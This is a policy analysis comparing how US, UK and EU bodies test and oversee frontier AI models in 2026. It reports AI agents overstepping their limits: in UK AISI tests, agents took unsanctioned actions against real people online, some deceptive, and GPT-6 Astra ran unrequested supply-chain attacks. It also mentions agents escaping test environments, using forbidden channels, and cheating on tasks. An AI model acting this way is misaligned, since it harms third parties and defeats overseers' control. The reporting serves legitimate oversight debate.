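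It matters which account is right. After a formal transfer, Congress would know whom to question about the three officials' work. Under an informal arrangement, Lutnick remains formally responsible while someone else may be giving the instructions, and a tester asked to soften a finding has no clear rule for whether to comply.

According to the Reuters item, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around April. If that is true, Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it to stop publishing, which makes it less clear that the White House seized CAISI from Commerce.

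The complaint about coordination has some merit. During the delay of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to deal with the White House offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, with Lutnick, and with CAISI's testers, and could reasonably wonder who would decide. Placing CAISI's leaders alongside the two White House officials might have shortened the process, but an agreement on who decides would have done so without moving anyone.

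### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. It is named after his preferred term for the technology. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That makes it closer to a unit of the president's office than to a part of the intelligence service.

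Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Neither Clayton nor his vice chairs come from the Commerce Department. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Pete Hegseth, who heads the War Department, and names Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

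The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It will also look at dangers to particular services, including banking, energy, transport and water.

At that meeting, the members agreed to commission a study from the president's outside council of science and technology advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last two go beyond the June order's benchmarks.

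The Force had already warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late notice of incidents or inadequate fixes. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. However, no new rule backed the Force's warning. According to a White House account, participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or regulations, and the charter leaves the Force to examine, among other questions, whether to make reporting a legal duty.

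The Justice Department set up its own task force on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as working with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It will pursue people who misuse or steal the technology, so it won't do much to test the models.

On December 3 the administration met the companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with Trump in September. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters item published by Channel NewsAsia, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards in place for internal controls, which are meant partly to stop models from getting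 into computer systems in unexpected ways. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

These promises are more definite than those the government had before. But each company hires its own auditor, and the White House statement, as Reuters reports it, includes no penalty for missing a deadline. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

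### The case for security agencies

A model's score on a cyber test is hard to interpret without knowing what attackers can already do. Releasing a model that finds only flaws hostile governments have exploited for years changes little, but a model that can do in an afternoon what a foreign team has been failing to do for months would be alarming, even if it scored only slightly above its predecessor. CAISI can readily compare models with one another, but it needs the intelligence agencies' help to compare them with what adversaries can do. The NSA watches foreign hackers and can learn which software flaws they use and which tools they have built.

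The NSA also employs people who routinely break into well-defended networks. They already hold security clearances, and they can tell whether a model-written attack would work outside a laboratory or be detected immediately.

Secrecy can make tests better because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on unpublished questions. A classified test can also include real, unfixed flaws that attackers could exploit if the test were published.

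Attackers are also already using AI, which strengthens the case for choosing an agency that can start work at once. Davis Wright Tremaine cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI than a year earlier. It also cites a report by Google's threat researchers on the first known attacker to exploit an unpublished flaw with a technique that AI had developed. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its figure deserves some caution. Still, models have shortened the time between finding a flaw and writing an attack for it, and a government that learns about a model's abilities on release day has lost the time it needed for repairs.

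The security argument is strongest on repairs, because the government can make them without any power over the developer. If a test shows a model breaking into software that banks use, the Treasury's clearinghouse can get the flaw confirmed and a patch distributed, and CISA can direct civilian federal agencies to protect themselves. This works even against an open-weight Chinese model, which no American official can recall once people have downloaded it.

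The case for the NSA also rests on its authority inside the government. CAISI had good testers, but nobody was obliged to listen to them. Under the order, the NSA director determines whether the rest of the framework applies to a model. The president and the war secretary also already rely on the NSA in a crisis, so an official who ignored its warning would be taking a personal risk that he would not have taken by ignoring a memo from NIST.

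### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Critics can dispute CAISI's published assessment of DeepSeek, but nobody outside the government can dispute a classified threshold. Outside researchers will also have no way to find the error if the NSA's tests miss something serious. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will pass the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually precedes federal standards. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that officials could widen or narrow their reviews without telling anyone.

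On December 3, for example, the White House reiterated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be right, but the Reuters report includes no evidence for it, so a cryptographer who doubted it would have nothing to examine.

Secret NSA testing can still be reviewed, because Congress has intelligence committees with cleared staff and the order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is a fair defense of keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker defense of keeping the conclusions secret, because the government could publish the score, the number of days of access and the names of the models it reviewed without revealing the questions. CAISI did something similar when it published DeepSeek's results on puzzles that it didn't release.

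### A threshold for cyber alone

The order's definition of a covered frontier model depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that gave excellent help with making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, and a model that tends to deceive its users might too. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical risks, but the June order doesn't assign anyone to designate models based on those risks.

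A capability threshold would also have been of limited use in the dispute over Fable. Everyone accepted that the underlying model was capable. They disagreed about whether its safeguards would hold, which can't be determined from a capability score.

A supporter of the order could reply that cyber was the urgent problem in June 2026 and a sensible place to begin. The science advisers' study will cover biosecurity and the control of models, and the administration could add benchmarks later, though for now there is only the study. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI and other parts of NIST to play a meaningful role in the reviews because they have so much of the expertise, and Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the framework. CAISI therefore probably continues to test for other dangers, but with less authority and no public results.

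### The NSA as a user of attack tools

The NSA protects American computers and also breaks into foreign ones, using software flaws that nobody has fixed. It has long had to choose between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and keeping it for its own use. The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Microsoft Windows that the agency built and then lost control of. Hackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

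Early access to a frontier model sharpens this mission conflict. For up to 30 days, the NSA may have a tool that can find many unknown flaws, before even the trusted partners have it. The order attaches "use" requirements to this access, which could forbid the agency from using the model in its own operations. The White House has kept secret the framework that determines whether they do.

The conflict doesn't clearly push toward leniency. An agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low, so that more models are covered, but it also has a reason to delay or withhold reports of some flaws it finds. The order puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and requires it to consult CISA, among others, so agencies with little use for unfixed flaws have a say. This is a real safeguard for any flaw that reaches the clearinghouse.

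The security agencies are also customers for AI. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes a June memorandum telling them to adopt AI faster. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders an update of the War Department's policy on autonomous weapons, so that the department adopts AI systems deliberately and keeps them within the chain of command. An agency that depends on a model for its missions may not want to declare that model unsafe.

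A department that uses AI has strong reasons to want reliable products, and the same memorandum requires that systems in the field be robust and controllable. But a department can turn against a supplier, as the War Department did with Anthropic in February. Four months later, the order gave an official of that department, the NSA's director, the final say on which of Anthropic's models need special handling. Even a fair decision would look suspect, and the secrecy would make that suspicion hard to dispel.

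Foreign developers have a simpler reason to avoid the testing. Ropes & Gray warns that their home governments may object if they give an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency. A European company could show the same model to a standards agency with much less trouble.

### Control from the top

Critics of CAISI's new reporting line told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the center could change or mute its findings to please the tech industry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues by contrast that open-ended orders of this kind give officials more ways to control AI companies, possibly including what their models may say.

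Both fears are plausible under the same arrangement. A president could ask for a milder finding on a company he or she favors, or a harsher one on a company he or she dislikes. There was pressure in both directions in 2026. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks helped to stop the May order in one night, and a month later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request that had no legal force.

Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with wide participation to become standards that companies feel they must meet. That would help with access, since few developers would want to be the only one to refuse. It would also give officials power without the usual limits, because companies can't easily appeal against an unofficial requirement.

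The Associated Press also reports that the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money by bringing it closer to Trump, which is a serious argument for a center with $10 million a year. Being formally part of Commerce had not protected the center, since the White House had still removed one director and stopped its publications. If the president's staff will intervene anyway, the testers may do better working alongside them, where they can at least explain what their results mean.

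But the benefit is still only a prediction, while publication has already halted, and by early November no increase in the center's budget had been reported. Influence that comes from access to a president can also vanish when he loses interest or leaves office. Representative Lori Trahan made a similar point about the Super Intelligence Force, saying it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Such authorization would require a law, and members of Congress have proposed several AI oversight bills, including the American AI Security Act.

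## The United Kingdom's institute in a science ministry

Britain's testing body started out close to the head of government, where CAISI's officials were heading in late 2026. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government created a taskforce on frontier AI with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Sunak and to the technology secretary. That November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and made it part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then nine months old. It has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025.

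In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the science ministry, DSIT, and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the move as part of building a stronger center of government. But UK AISI built up its staff, budget and ties to the security agencies during its 32 months in DSIT, so it is still a good example of what a science ministry can do as a host.

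### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also gained a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and it would partner with the defense ministry's science laboratory.

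Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, which was mostly true of its research on the models themselves. Ten days later, in a written statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government told Parliament that some risks might come from AI models as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute's *About* page still lists research on alignment, meaning how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and on control, meaning how to oversee systems that don't. When Lutnick renamed the American center four months later, he went further by giving it the new job of helping American companies compete.

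The AI Now Institute, a research group, criticized the partnership with the defense laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier models in defense and national security, where the models' weaknesses could endanger security. DSIT described the partnership only as a way to assess risks, so AI Now's concern is about where it might lead. If the UK institute came to help the armed forces adopt AI, it would have the same mission conflict as the NSA.

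DSIT already had a mission conflict of its own. In the same press release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models its institute tested, on using AI to help the British economy grow. DSIT's annual report (2026) put growth and prosperity first among its four priorities and trustworthy technology third. But the institute went on to publish several alarming findings about Anthropic's models in 2026, which is fairly good evidence that the ministry's interest in growth didn't stop the institute from reporting problems.

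### Borrowing from the security agencies

UK AISI gained many of a security agency's advantages by hiring from one and working with others. Adam Beaumont, its interim director from September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and counterpart to the NSA. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organizations defend against hackers. The NCSC can help it judge whether an attack a model carries out in a test would matter in practice.

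The institute has two heads of equal rank. One leads the research, and the other, the director, handles policy, operations and relations with the security agencies, according to *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 job advertisement. This lets a scientist lead the research without also being a national security official. The advertisement lists British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and many Europeans as eligible for the director's job, but not Americans. That rules out many people who have worked at the leading AI companies.

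The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was also AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. She could take a worrying test result to the prime minister without going through a minister's office, but only because she held both jobs. Burnham's July reorganization provided for a prime ministerial adviser on AI, and if he chose someone other than Leung, the institute would have to rely on its new position in the Cabinet Office.

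Transformer reports that UK AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI does, and that it contributes to the work of regulators. UK AISI also seems to find more weaknesses in models. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since developers choose what to report and CAISI may have shared its findings privately. But the same pattern appears in reports from two rival companies, which makes it difficult to dismiss.

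The British arrangement weakens the argument that only a security agency can do this work. A civilian institute got help from intelligence officials and continued to publish results on hacking, while the White House had CAISI stop doing so. Like the NSA, GCHQ breaks into foreign networks and so has reasons to want some software flaws kept secret, but nobody has given it the final say over which models need special handling. Outsiders can't tell how much the institute leaves out of its publications at its security partners' request.

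### Staff, money and computing power

The table compares the two bodies in 2026.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual funding | £66 million, or about $89 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with half of a two-year loan |
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Fewer than about 67 |
| Computing power | Priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion | Rented cloud computers for the DeepSeek assessment |
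| Testing record | More than 30 models | 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

The American staff figure comes from Transformer's ratio of more than three to one. The £1.5 billion pays for a computing program that the institute shares with other researchers, so it does not belong in the institute's budget total. The testing records also measure different things, because a team can evaluate the same model several times.

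Transformer described the British budget in the summer of 2026 as almost six times the American one. In November the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two differ mainly in how they count CAISI's money. Transformer included half of the loan and the Associated Press didn't. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October, and at that rate £66 million is $89 million. The ratios are then

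89 / 15 ≈ 5.9 and 89 / 10 = 8.9

The first matches Transformer's figure, but the second is closer to nine than to eight. The Associated Press may have used a lower figure for the British budget. A ratio of eight implies about $80 million, or £60 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that UK AISI received £240 million in the government's 2025 Spending Review, which would be £60 million a year if spread over four years. The American loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the larger ratio is the better guide from October 2026.

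The budget gap between the institute and CAISI is likely to grow. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget to £106 million, about fourteen times CAISI's $10 million.

Most offers for the institute's technical jobs total between £65,000 and £145,000 in base salary and technical allowance. The government also pays almost 29% of the base salary into a pension. The advertised range for the director, who runs half the institute, was £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher can earn nearly as much. AI companies can pay far more, but over a hundred technical people have taken jobs at the institute, probably partly for early access to unreleased models.

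Slow hiring was another obstacle. British civil service jobs normally go through open competition, while AI companies often take a week from application to first day. In 2024 UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for an exception. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them, and the Commission let the institute fill a small number of posts under a "class approval", which approves a type of job and a way of hiring for it in advance.

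According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the conditions for these recruitment exceptions included several technical and behavioral interviews, regular reports and close monitoring. The Commission publishes the more senior exceptions. It later raised the number of exceptions DSIT was allowed and offered the same approach to other organizations. But such exceptions give departments specialist skills for a fixed period, so the institute may have to replace or rehire some of these people just as they become most useful.

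### The 32-step attack

UK AISI has measured the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It began with simple tests and made them harder as models improved. Many of the tests are short puzzles that each require one skill. A real attacker has to combine dozens of skills to get from one computer to the next, so the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

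In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, The Decoder reported. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes this as a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to the institute's results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, before.

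Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. With 6 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that the institute was also building harder tests with active defenses. A company whose security staff notice an intruder and respond would be harder to take over than these simulations.

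Even so, an official could use this result. It includes the task, how long it would take a human and the number of successes, and banks or power companies can learn from it that they may have less time to fix their weaknesses than they thought.

### The runs on the open internet

In July 2026 the institute's testing affected people outside it. Its staff ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times across seven models. The agents had permission to attack certain simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had also connected the agents to the live internet so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's.

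In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off. The AI Security Institute declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering the activity. That figure doesn't include the time the agents were active before anyone noticed.

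Scientific American reports that the institute found no evidence the agents had harmed anyone. But the institute called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents hadn't broken out of a sealed system. According to OpenAI's account, the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the open internet. The institute identified this as a possible contributing cause. Some of the 19 actions may therefore reflect unclear instructions as well as the models' tendencies, although most people would expect a hired security tester to know not to target strangers.

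The institute, a public body, had put members of the public at risk in a test they knew nothing about. To its credit, it investigated the incident and published the numbers, but it was investigating its own conduct. No AI regulator existed to ask whether the test should have gone ahead in that form.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

On September 28, the institute reported its results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the cyber classifiers off, this time entirely in simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026).

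The difference affects testers as well as potential victims. If runs are independent, ten runs would miss the behavior about 3% of the time at Astra's rate and about half the time at the older model's rate. The test measured Astra's behavior without the classifiers that are switched on for ordinary users, so it can't give the rate for the public version.

The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes outside its task or breaks the rules. Its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Early access would then be more valuable, because testers would need more time with each model to find the same behavior.

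### Access that others can withdraw

UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

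It's unclear how much access the institute lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed any loss beyond the one model. The institute had tested Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, so it had access to at least one leading model shortly before these reports.

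On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the American government but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

These events show a weakness that money, talent and the choice of host department can't fix. Britain has the larger institute, but American companies make most of the models it needs to test, and those companies have more to fear from the US government than from the British one. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company.

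### An institute without a law

The institute can't block a release. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, advise ministers or publish the result. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, didn't commit to any and said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

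Under that approach, a data protection regulator can act when a company misuses personal data with an AI model, and an equality regulator can act on a discriminatory hiring tool. The approach works less well for a dangerous ability that a model has before anyone uses it. None of those regulators is responsible for deciding whether a developer should release a model that can take over a company network.

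UK AISI also has no statutory basis. It was a directorate of DSIT, so Burnham could move it without a vote in Parliament. Its research and funding survived the move, but no law required him to preserve them. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganizations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

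The Cabinet Office's closeness to the prime minister is an advantage, but the office also took charge of spreading AI through the civil service. The institute now belongs to a department with a strong interest in using the products the institute tests. The October funding package included up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models in a new biosecurity laboratory. A government that accepts such help may be reluctant to publish bad news about the companies providing it, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

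### The call for a bill and a regulator

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government had no such bill, and it had rejected a "kill switch" to turn off AI models in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such a switch would work only with international agreement on when to use it.

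Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced his own bill that month to ban superintelligent AI. The bill defines this as AI that could cause serious security damage by displacing or evading human authorities. Its first debate was due on November 13. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

Narayan shifted the government's position slightly in October, when he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill already in the House of Lords so that organizations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting rules might apply only to victims of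 incidents, such as operators of essential services.

The October budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could fill the gap that the institute's July tests exposed if it is independent enough to investigate another government body. Without legal powers, it would still depend on developers to hand over their records.

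The best argument against turning UK AISI into the regulator is that companies may share less with a body that can punish them. Developers currently show the institute part of how they build their models, and a separate regulator could use the institute's test results without damaging that relationship. But in September the developers' goodwill was of little use once their own government had reportedly asked them to wait, which weakens the case for relying on goodwill alone.

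A law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. It would do little about models that companies use only internally in the United States, and developers might release their products in Britain later, or not at all. The European Union, with more than six times Britain's population, has more bargaining power and has already written duties for AI developers into law.

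## The European Union's AI Office inside the Commission

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and agents. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and require its developer to withdraw it from the EU market. UK AISI has more testers but can only ask developers to cooperate.

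All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed.

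### Why a Commission department enforces the rules

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT. The Commission created it in January 2024, about seven weeks after lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI Act but before they formally adopted it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) explains that the preparations were too urgent to wait for the law. A separate agency would have needed its own legislation.

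Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Office therefore has a firmer basis in law than CAISI or UK AISI, but the Act protects the enforcement work more than the Office itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*, the Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and it leaves the Commission free to organize its own departments. A future Commission could merge or split the Office without a vote in the European Parliament, but it would still have to enforce the rules.

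Lawmakers could also have left the models to national regulators, as they largely did with data protection. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed the EU's data protection law, where 27 countries have their own authorities, some with too few resources. The argument is stronger for frontier models, because a model is much the same in every member state. National regulators would have to repeat each other's tests or wait for one of them to finish, and good testers are so scarce that even one team would be hard to staff.

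### What national authorities keep

National market surveillance authorities enforce most rules on AI systems, which are products that companies build with models, such as a tool for sorting job applications. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), these authorities check systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved some of this work to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, national authorities keep responsibility for several exceptions to the first group,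 including systems for critical infrastructure, courts and regulated products, and systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's jurisdiction can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the system's underlying model, the Office must provide, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

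The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before they go on sale, though outside certification bodies will do the testing at the developer's expense. Much of this work is still to come because lawmakers postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

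### The powers over models

The Act lists the powers roughly in order of severity. The table summarizes Article 91 and the European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state the purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with its own staff or outside experts | The information under Article 91 is insufficient, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
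| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The step is necessary and appropriate; risk reduction needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower limit, 1% or €7.5 million, for a developer that refuses to provide information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists both refusals under the 3% limit. Under the lower limit, a developer with something to hide might refuse access and accept a small fine to avoid a large one for what testers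 would find.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission use Article 92 to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the highest level that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not add restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so that the developer can't collect the test questions.

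The July regulation also lets the Commission block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if the model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act. The Commission can then act about as quickly as Lutnick did with his letter to Anthropic, but it must first make at least a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. It must also give the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing before imposing a fine.

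The AI Act doesn't make developers wait for approval before they release a model. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which gives the AI Office some warning, but they can go ahead unless the Office intervenes. A model that a company keeps for its own use is harder for the Office to oversee, because most of the duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market.

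The law firm CMS observes that the AI Office lacks some of the investigative tools that the Commission has under its laws on online platforms and digital markets. The July regulation narrows the gap in access to models but includes no power to search a developer's premises for records.

### The first requests for information

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow the rules since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

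The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office, so he may have seen the requests himself.

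According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations of models and how developers monitor them after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

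The second set gives developers a reason to cooperate early, because the companies that had stayed away from the informal talks got a formal request. The first appears to be partly a reaction to incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments or used forbidden channels to communicate. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, links the requests to these incidents. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

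The AI Office has also opened channels for information that developers might not volunteer. Employees and contractors of model developers can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Their reports could help the Office monitor models that a company uses only internally, since outsiders may not know what to ask about. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer under Article 89. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

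By early December the Commission did not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a developer. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must first collect documents and can evaluate a model for compliance only when those documents aren't enough. But the Commission also wasn't fully equipped to evaluate models. According to etailment, the Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

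Those environments determine how much of its access the AI Office can use. The Office can test an ordinary model over the internet, as a customer would use it, but criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal a copy of a frontier model's weights. Without a safe place to keep such a copy, European testers would have to work on the developer's own computers. The right to demand weights would then be much less useful, because the company under examination would control the computers used to test its model.

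### Staff, pay and nationality

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned.

| Date | Staff at the time | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | Not yet operating | About 100 |
| May 2024 | Not yet operating | More than 140 by June 2024 |
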